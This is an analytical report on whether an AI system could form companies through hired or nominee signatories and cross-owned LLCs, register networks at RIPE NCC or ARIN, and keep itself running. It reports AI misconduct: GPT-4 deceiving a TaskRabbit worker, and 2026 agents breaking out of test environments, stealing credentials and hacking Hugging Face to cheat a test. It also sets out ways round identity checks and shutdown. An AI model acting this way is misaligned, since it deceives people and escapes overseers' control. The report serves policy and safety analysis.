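The last two columns are inferences from the registries' published rules, not results of tests.

A human owner who uses an AI agent passes every check in person, and the agent can do the paperwork. The registry would not notice if the owner gradually stopped making the decisions. A 2016 post on Oxford Law Blogs warned that autonomous systems could be so useful that humans grow complacent and leave them in charge of companies in practice. It added that company law barely addressed the systems or their programmers.

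An AI system with a hired signatory would do about as well. Suppose again that it takes C's place behind Example Hosting, and that Ms A knows she works for it. Without mentioning the AI system, she could truthfully answer every question that de Wit says the RIPE NCC asks about a new member.

An AI system that no person is knowingly helping might invent a company officer. This would fail any check that requires a real person to appear, but most company applications at either registry never reach such a check. ARIN's staff flag requests that look suspicious, so an application naming an invented officer would probably lead to a video call more often than the average application.

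The applicant may also face a stricter check before it reaches a registry, when it forms its company. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and new directors must now prove their identity to Companies House. An AI system therefore could not form a UK company without a real person's involvement or stolen identity. Delaware has no comparable check on an LLC's owners. Whether an AI-directed applicant needs a real person may therefore depend more on where its company is formed than on which registry it applies to.

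### Companies under an algorithm's control

In law a computer program is property, so it cannot own anything or sign a contract. But Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American company law lets a program do both in practice. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2014) suggested that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal structure for software that runs by itself.

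*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a program could direct a company. A founder forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a given program decides. The founder transfers the program and its machines to the company and then leaves. The company can still own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but no human governs it from inside. It remains subject to regulation, and a state could still try to dissolve it.

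Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputed this reading of the law. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer concluded, in a passage Bayern quotes, that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also argued that the statutes provide for management only by members or managers. In an earlier blog post, he cited New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as evidence that managers must be human.

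Bayern's reply on the pronouns is convincing, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. He also points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a separate section lets some LLCs continue after their last member leaves. But under that section's general rule, an LLC without members dissolves, which supports Scherer more than Bayern acknowledges. Virginia's statute is more favourable to Bayern, since it expressly covers an LLC that has no members when it begins. He needs only one favourable state, because American courts decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. Foreign courts are less predictable. According to the Oxford post, it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate such novel uses of a foreign company form.

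The dispute over companies with no members matters less because a variant avoids it. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has the member that the statute requires, but no human member. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, called Bayern's claim about memberless companies questionable but accepted that this pair would work. LoPucki also argued that founders could put corporations and partnerships under a program's control in similar ways. According to Bayern, Scherer also appears to accept that private parties could make such arrangements work in practice, whatever the statutes intend.

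These are arguments about what courts would do. Bayern supports his argument with statutory text, drafting rules and rulings on ordinary companies, not with a case in which a court had to decide whether a program could run an LLC.

LoPucki and Bayern disagree most about whether the result is welcome. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to be most successful in crime, because they would be harder to catch and impossible to punish. Companies can also move easily to the most lenient jurisdiction, and governments, above all in the United States, often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. By 2018, a federal bill to make American companies name their controllers had been pending for nine years, and LoPucki thought it unlikely to pass. Its successor, the Corporate Transparency Act, passed but no longer covers American companies.

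### What the legal technique would change at a registry

Both registries would still require a signatory under either version of the technique. Two LLCs that own each other have no officers unless their operating agreements provide for some, so the program would have to appoint a human to sign. Bayern similarly suggests that the program could keep a lawyer on retainer to respond to lawsuits.

ARIN does not ask about owners, and operating agreements are private. If ARIN did ask who was behind this person, it would find that companies A and B owned each other, which would be a better warning sign than anything in Example Hosting's papers. Bayern adds that a program or its promoter could give a false name as the member.

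Cross-ownership would protect the AI system against its human helpers. If Ms A held all the shares in Example Hosting, she could dismiss the AI system and keep the money, and no court would help it recover anything. Bayern calls an arrangement that depends on one human member fragile because the member could rewrite the operating agreement at any time. A hired officer of two companies that own each other could still resign, talk to the police or steal from an account, but could not lawfully take over the business.

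An AI system might not need a new legal structure, because there is already a market for directors who follow instructions. LoPucki describes nominee directors, who lend their names to companies in offshore jurisdictions and elsewhere. Their contracts typically provide that an "authorized person" will send them instructions and that the client can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Two individuals each appeared as director of more than 4,000 companies. The law requires directors to act in what they believe to be each company's best interests, but nobody can exercise independent judgment over that many companies.

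LoPucki counts a company as algorithmic even if all its directors are human, provided that they follow a program's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control the program. Existing rules against hidden control are poorly suited to such a company. UK law, for instance, requires companies to disclose a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI system is not a person, so on a literal reading the company would not have to disclose it.

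Where anti-money-laundering rules cover the firms that supply nominees, though, those firms have to identify their clients, so an AI system buying a nominee's services would again need a human name. LoPucki's claim that algorithmic entities could "easily" buy such services is an inference from how the market works for human clients.

### New statutes on AI and companies

Most American legislation on legal personhood for AI rejects it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost that criticises these laws, Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and by late June bills were pending in five more states. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, had challenged Utah's law in court, and the case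 was undecided.

These laws would do little to stop the companies Bayern describes, because in his argument the legal person is the LLC and the program is only something its operating agreement refers to. Declaring that software is not a person does not by itself change what an LLC may agree to do.

Two state bills address the question more directly. One in the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from being an officer, director or manager of any company, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission describes a similar bar in Ohio's House Bill 469. If enacted, they could invalidate an operating agreement that makes a program the manager, at least for companies formed in those states. They would not obviously affect Ms A, because she holds the office herself and a director may take advice from any source. Such a ban would also do little to help a registry, since an applicant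 hiding an AI system would not list it as a director.

Delaware may move in the opposite direction. In July 2026 its secretary of state and the head of Norm AI, a company that builds legal software, announced a plan for a new legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 30 November, describes the draft:

- An AI agent manages the company, which needs no directors, executives or employees.
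- One member, either a human or another company, must supply its capital. The member is not liable for the company's debts unless it leaves the company short of capital or uses it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking.
- A committee of state officials decides who may take part in a 30-month trial, and each company's test generally lasts no more than 24 months.
- The company must tell prospective business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity.

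According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the AI agent would also have to keep a log of its activities. The legislature was due to consider the bill after returning in January 2027.

Critics focus on the limits to the member's liability. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for the harm such companies might cause. Frank Burns, a state legislator, expected the limits to "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). In late October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports his concern that the plan could protect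 AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. The secretary of state has answered that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

An AIC running a hosting business could be eligible at ARIN, which accepts businesses legally formed in its region. The draft excludes banking, and Delaware Public Media reports that it excludes financial services generally, but neither mentions internet services. An officer must sign ARIN's contract, so a company without officers could not sign unless the member or the agent appointed one. ARIN would presumably count as a business partner, so the company would have to tell it that an AI system was in charge. ARIN's policy manual and contract contain no rule on what its staff should do with that information.

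The AIC would therefore be the easiest AI-run applicant to recognise. An operator who wanted to hide the AI system could use an ordinary LLC, which requires no committee approval or disclosure. Delaware's proposal might help registries only if honest AI-run businesses routinely used the new form, so that an undeclared AI-run business looked suspicious.

### Who would be liable

A registry can enforce its contract against the company that signed it, no matter who or what directs the company. Punishing a crime or compensating a victim is harder, because it normally requires a person or a company with money.

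When a human owner uses an AI agent, courts have a familiar defendant. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The section does not create a new liability, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

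A hired signatory would take on much of the risk. Ms A owes duties to the company as its director, and if she knows that it shelters criminals, she may be committing a crime. Investigators could arrest her, as they did the director of WorkTitans. The RIPE NCC's five-year ban for false data might cover her even if the AI system supplied the data and she passed it on in good faith. In that case, though, a fraud charge would probably fail for lack of intent.

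If nobody knowingly helped the AI system, there may be nobody to prosecute. A person whose identity it stole is a victim, and an employee it deceived did not knowingly do anything wrong. Bayern leaves open whether software-controlled companies make fraud too difficult to police, because fraud requires human intent. The company itself could still be sued. If it fails to respond, it can lose by default, and a court could then let the claimant seize its money and machines.

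Whoever built or released the AI system is another possible defendant, and California's rule explicitly covers developers. That would help a victim only if investigators could establish which system was in charge and who made it. An AI system running on rented servers under an invented name might leave little evidence of either.

### What tests of AI systems have measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured some of the abilities an AI system would need to act without a knowing helper. The institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) studied whether AI systems could copy themselves to new machines without human help. It divided this into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), installing copies elsewhere,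 and keeping those copies running.

The team built 20 families of tasks, ran five leading models on them, and measured how often each model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when the team used only the hardest version of each. Models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. The team concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

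Success within ten attempts is a generous measure. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That measure may suit a cloud provider that lets strangers keep retrying, but it overstates an applicant's chances at a registry that keeps records. Under the RIPE NCC's five-year ban, a failed attempt makes the next one harder if the applicant reuses any name.

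Scores have risen quickly since then. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put success on its self-replication tests at about 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for the best models of 2025. These figures combine different abilities, so they do not show whether identity checks remained the weak point. The institute also noted that a real attempt would require completing several steps in sequence without being detected, and doubted that current models could do this.

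Those models are now old. WHYY reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that AI developers have disclosed dozens of incidents of models going rogue. These incidents are evidence of technical skill and of agents acting outside their instructions, but not of whether an agent could pass as a company director, which depends more on documents, faces and conversation than on breaking into servers. The 2025 failures on identity checks should therefore count as a lower bound on what newer systems can do, and how well those systems would do now is unknown.

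OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which the model deceived a human helper. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Human researchers assisted the model, and a single example gives no success rate. The trial is also weak evidence of how many people would sign a contract as a company director, because a director signs under their own name, whereas somebody who solves a puzzle risks nothing.

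A synthetic document has passed an identity check in at least one published test. In 2024 a reporter for the news site 404 Media got through a cryptocurrency exchange's check with an image of a passport that did not exist. A human ran that test, on a single service, and it did not cover iDenfy, the service the RIPE NCC uses. iDenfy also checks the person presenting the document, so an image of a passport is not enough to pass.

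The RIPE NCC could measure its exposure by submitting known forgeries among its ordinary applications. If iDenfy passed ten out of 200, the estimated pass rate for such forgeries would be about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%. The result would apply only to forgeries as good as those tested, so the registry would have to repeat the test as forgeries improved. It would also need to test how often its staff ask company signatories for identity documents, because a document check cannot catch someone who is never asked for documents.

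### Whether the need for a signatory is a real barrier

There is a good case that needing a human signatory is an obstacle for an AI system. Anyone it hires can quit, steal or go to the police, and it cannot threaten them in person or meet them to judge whether they are reliable. The signatory would also know that the police could arrest nobody else. Someone who fronts for a human criminal can offer to testify against the boss in return for a lighter sentence, but would gain little by testifying against software. Sensible people would therefore ask for a lot of money or refuse.

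Companies House and ARIN are also moving towards checks that require a physical person. Each additional shell company needs another willing person to show registries and banks a different face. A host like Virtualine, which claimed to have spare companies ready, would need a supply of such people. RepliBench's finding on identity checks supports this view, but only for the models of early 2025.

However, human criminals have faced the same obstacle for years and have often overcome it. Golestan invented officers, impostors used metaspinner's name, and other owners hid behind front directors. All of them got past the checks that an AI system would face, without its ability to write thousands of fluent letters a day.

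A signatory would not have to know about the AI system. Nominee directors already receive instructions in writing from clients they may never meet. An AI system could present itself as a foreign businessman who prefers e-mail, and pay on time. The director would have no particular reason to suspect that no human was involved, and would weigh the risks of the job as any other nominee does. RepliBench reached a similar conclusion about replication in general, that the missing abilities could come from better models or from human assistance.

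The two sides mostly disagree about trust. If people sign for strangers only after a personal introduction or a long record of payment, finding a signatory would be a serious obstacle for an AI system with no contacts. If money sent in advance is enough, the obstacle is small. LoPucki's figures on nominee directors favour the second possibility, but they come from an offshore industry whose clients had gone through an intermediary. RepliBench did not test how nominees would respond to an unknown client that communicates only in writing, but researchers could do so with consent and supervision.

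Under current rules, the need for a signatory looks like a real barrier to an AI system that has no human helper and has to pass a live check. It is a weak barrier to a system that has found one willing adult with a passport, since the registry would see the same papers as in any other shell-company application. Most of the evidence for both judgments concerns human applicants, so applying it to AI systems is an inference.

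Questions about control could make the hired signatory's position harder, depending on their wording. Beneficial ownership rules cover the persons who own or control a company, so Ms A could truthfully answer that no person controls Example Hosting except its director and shareholder. To find out about an AI system, a registry would have to ask whether anyone or anything else, including software, decides what the company does. Ms A would then have to disclose the system or lie, and a proven lie would be grounds for ending the contract.

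## Would an AI gain from running its own network?

A registry can question Ms A only if the AI system behind Example Hosting applies for a registration. The system could rent a server from an ordinary hosting company instead, and no registry would know about it. Registering makes sense only if an AS number and a prefix are worth the money and the exposure.

### What the smallest independent host costs

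The smallest independent host needs an AS number, a /24 of IPv4 addresses (most networks ignore announcements of anything smaller), an upstream provider and a server. The registries publish their prices, but upstream providers and data centres often quote a price for each customer.

For 2026, the RIPE NCC (2025) charges each new LIR account a €1,000 sign-up fee and €1,800 a year, plus €50 for each AS number. Members chose the scheme for 2027 by 1,547 votes to 1,479 (Filip, 2026, *Voting Report General Meeting May 2026*). It raises the annual fee to €1,894 but covers the first AS number. A company that joins in January 2027 will therefore pay €2,894 in its first year, including the sign-up fee. One that joins later in the year will pay less, because new members pay the annual fee pro rata (RIPE NCC, *Billing, Payment and Fees*).

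A sponsored customer pays much less. Scaleblade, a sponsor, introduced a yearly fee of £65 per AS number when the RIPE NCC began charging sponsors €50 for each one. ARIN's fees are also low. Its *Fee Schedule* for 2026 lists $50 for an organisation record and $275 a year for up to three AS numbers, a /24 and a small IPv6 block. ARIN (2026) announced that the annual fee will rise by 5% in 2027.

| Item | Price | Time |
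|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC membership with one AS number | €2,894 in the first year, then €1,894 a year (2027 fees) | Days, if the papers are in order |
| Or an AS number through a sponsor | £65 a year at Scaleblade | Days, plus any checks by the sponsor |
| Or an ARIN record and AS number | $325 in the first year (2026 fees) | About two business days for a reply on the record, then the request for the number |
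| A /24 from the RIPE NCC's waiting list | No extra charge for members | About 15 months |
| Or a /24 bought from another holder | The seller's price, plus $187.50 at ARIN | However long it takes to find a seller and pass the transfer checks |
| Upstream provider, rack space and server | €300 a month, an assumption for illustration | Probably weeks, if somebody has to install equipment |

In Golestan's deals, which date from 2018 or earlier, IPv4 addresses cost $13 to $19 each. A /24 would have cost $3,328 to $4,864 at those prices, but prices may have changed since then. Without any IPv4 addresses, the first year as a RIPE NCC member costs €6,494 if the €300 assumption is right.

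A small rented server costs $5 to $10 a month, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). The price normally includes an address and a connection, and the customer can often start using the server within minutes. At $10 a month, a year's rental costs less than a fiftieth of the independent host's first-year bill. Some server companies also announce a customer's own prefix from a rented machine. This would save the independent host most of the €300 a month, but the host would again depend on an account that somebody else can close.

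Processors would probably cost an AI system more. A $10 server cannot run a leading AI model, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 2026 paper, notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. The system would have to pay for this hardware, or steal the use of it, whether or not it had an AS number. To run copies of itself, it needs processors and an outgoing connection, and it can get both while using someone else's addresses.

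### What a number of its own buys

The main benefit is that the host can change suppliers and keep its addresses. Suppose Example Hosting runs a website on a rented server and the provider closes the account. The address stays with the provider, so the company has to rent another server, restore its data from a backup and point its domain name to the new address. If it held its own prefix, it could ask a second upstream provider to announce the same addresses, and nothing would change for its customers.

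This is valuable to a business whose customers rely on particular addresses, for example because their firewalls admit only those addresses. It is much less useful to an AI system that mainly needs to reach other computers, or whose visitors find it by a domain name.

The host also controls the mailbox for complaints about its addresses, but a determined complainant can find its upstream providers in public routing tables and write to them.

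### What it costs in exposure

A registered network leaves records that a rented account does not. The RIPE NCC names the holder in its public database, while the customer of a cloud company appears only in that company's private files. The upstream provider and the data centre have contracts, invoices and perhaps bank details. If the host owns its machines, police can search the building that houses them, as FIOD did when it seized the 800 servers in the WorkTitans case.

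Other networks can also block a small host much more easily than a customer of a large cloud company. If everything in a /24 belongs to one rogue operator, a defender can block all 256 addresses without harming anyone else, whereas blocking a large cloud company's addresses would cut off thousands of ordinary businesses. In the July 2026 debate on RIPE's security list, Jeroen (2026) complained that abusive customers of the largest cloud companies "can just rotate through new accounts". He gave no figures, but this would be harder for an operator with a single AS number.

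An AI system could not avoid the public record by announcing unregistered numbers. Jeroen points out that anyone can compare the registries' published files with the routing tables and find such announcements. He also says that operators have received reports of them for decades and done little, so detection would not guarantee a response.

These drawbacks mostly affect operators with something to hide. An AI-directed company with law-abiding customers would lose little by appearing in a public database, and registration might even reassure those customers.

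### How analysts expect a rogue AI to find computers

Researchers who study how AI systems might escape human control have focused on computing power. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR, a non-profit then known as ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation in July 2023. In this model, AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles.

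METR developed the idea in its 2024 rogue replication threat model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, says an AI system would have to earn money, acquire computing resources, keep copies running on new machines and adjust to security measures. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, divides the problem in a similar way. Neither list includes a registered network as a separate requirement. The survey also says that models were poor at setting up lasting deployments, which suggests that running routers and managing supplier contracts would have been even harder for them.

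The strongest argument against owning a network comes from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes stages by which an AI agent could become independent of people. At one stage, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, including cloud rent, but still runs on a single host or an account that depends on an identity check. Closing the account stops the agent, however much money it has. At the next stage, the agent treats every machine as disposable and survives as long as it starts new copies faster than others shut them down.

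In a simple model, spreading out helps an AI's copies survive. Suppose each copy starts another every five days on average and runs for ten days on average before someone shuts it down. If the shutdowns are independent, the descendants of a single copy have a 50% chance of eventually dying out. With ten initial copies, that chance is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1%. But if all ten use one registered prefix, an upstream provider could cut them all off at once, so the shutdowns are no longer independent. A second upstream provider reduces that risk, but defenders could still block the prefix.

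Renting a server is also cheaper than running a network. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At that rate, it could rent twenty $10 servers each month and keep most of its income, but would need about four months to cover the RIPE NCC's first-year fees. The $200 comes from one reported case and does not account for the cost of running the model. In a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, the agent Manus completed only 2.5%, though newer systems probably do better. Some cloud and AI services also accept cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account, whereas ARIN accepts only US dollars.

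An AI system willing to break the law could avoid paying for computing by taking over other people's machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an experimental program that spread across a test network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices. It ran on the machines it had broken into, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. Criminals already use a version of this technique. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the security firm Symantec found an agent, built by people, that looks for exposed AI systems, takes them over and leaves their owners to pay for the computing. Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had.

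An AI system inside an AI company might not need any machines beyond the company's own. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 METR study of whether AI systems could start unauthorised copies of themselves on such machines. It suggests that a model might take extra computing power to finish a task, because training rewards models for solving problems aggressively. That motive would not give the model a reason to form a company or apply for an AS number.

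### What agents did in 2026

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment. OpenAI's technical report describes the outside systems they used:

- They found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with one another.
- They took over a customer's container, an isolated software environment, at the cloud company Modal and relayed traffic through it.
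- They stored files and attack code in somebody else's account at another service.
- They controlled hijacked Hugging Face machines through a public Hugging Face dataset, which the machines checked for new commands every five seconds.

The dataset served as a control server, a service criminals buy from rogue hosts. The agents got it for free, at a well-known company's address that defenders would be reluctant to block.

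On two other occasions, agents at OpenAI came closer to building hosting. In May, one used an exposed credential to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face, which is a program that passes on internet traffic. On 19 July, others created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, in OpenAI's own cloud account. The proxy and the load balancers ran on systems that somebody else had registered and paid for. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* similarly says that throughout the July incident the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power.

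The published details of other incidents fit this pattern. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, and some of its agents used public wiki pages as message boards. In October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, which maintains a mathematics benchmark. When the agents could no longer reach the site directly, they tried other network routes and third-party services, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

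No agent in these incidents is known to have formed a company, applied for an AS number or bought addresses. In a variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, posted on the forum LessWrong, self-replicating AI systems spread without human oversight from mid-2026. Agents escaped their test environments that summer, but no public report describes a population of them earning enough to cover its own costs.

This is weak evidence about an AI system that wanted to keep running for years. The agents were trying to finish test tasks within hours or days, so they had no use for addresses that would still work the next year. Reporting is also skewed towards break-ins, because victims notice them, so a network registered with convincing documents and used quietly would not appear in any of these accounts.

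### When owning a network might pay

Owning a network becomes more attractive when rented accounts are often closed. After its first year, the independent host in the example costs about €5,500 a year. If each closed account costs an AI system €50 in lost rent and rebuilding, the network pays for itself only if it prevents about 110 closures a year, or two a week. If the system must instead pay someone €500 to show a passport for each new account, preventing 11 closures a year is enough. The cost of paying people to pass identity checks may therefore matter more than registry fees.

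An AI system that sold hosting would have a better reason to register its own network. Its income would depend on customers who expect to keep their addresses, and it would benefit from the same control over complaints as any rogue host. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI systems acting alone. Criminals who run hosting businesses already register networks when it suits them, and agents would make the paperwork easier.

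Scale alone is a weaker reason to run a network. An AI system with hundreds of servers might well want to own them, but it could keep them in a data centre and use the data centre's addresses. It would need its own AS number mainly if it wanted several upstream providers or several sites under the same addresses. A large network also attracts more attention. If cloud companies had closed the system's accounts because of abuse, blocklist operators would probably have the same evidence and could list the new network soon after it appeared.

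Experienced rogue hosts have faced this choice for years, and most of those that Spamhaus tracks now assemble their service from rented parts. An AI system trying to keep itself running would probably do the same, at least while accounts are easy to replace. That could change if cloud companies started to require a live identity check for every new account. Registering a network might then become the easier way to get online, because ARIN refers only about one in seven requests for new organisation records to its team that does live identity checks. The system would still have to find an upstream provider with looser checks than the cloud companies.
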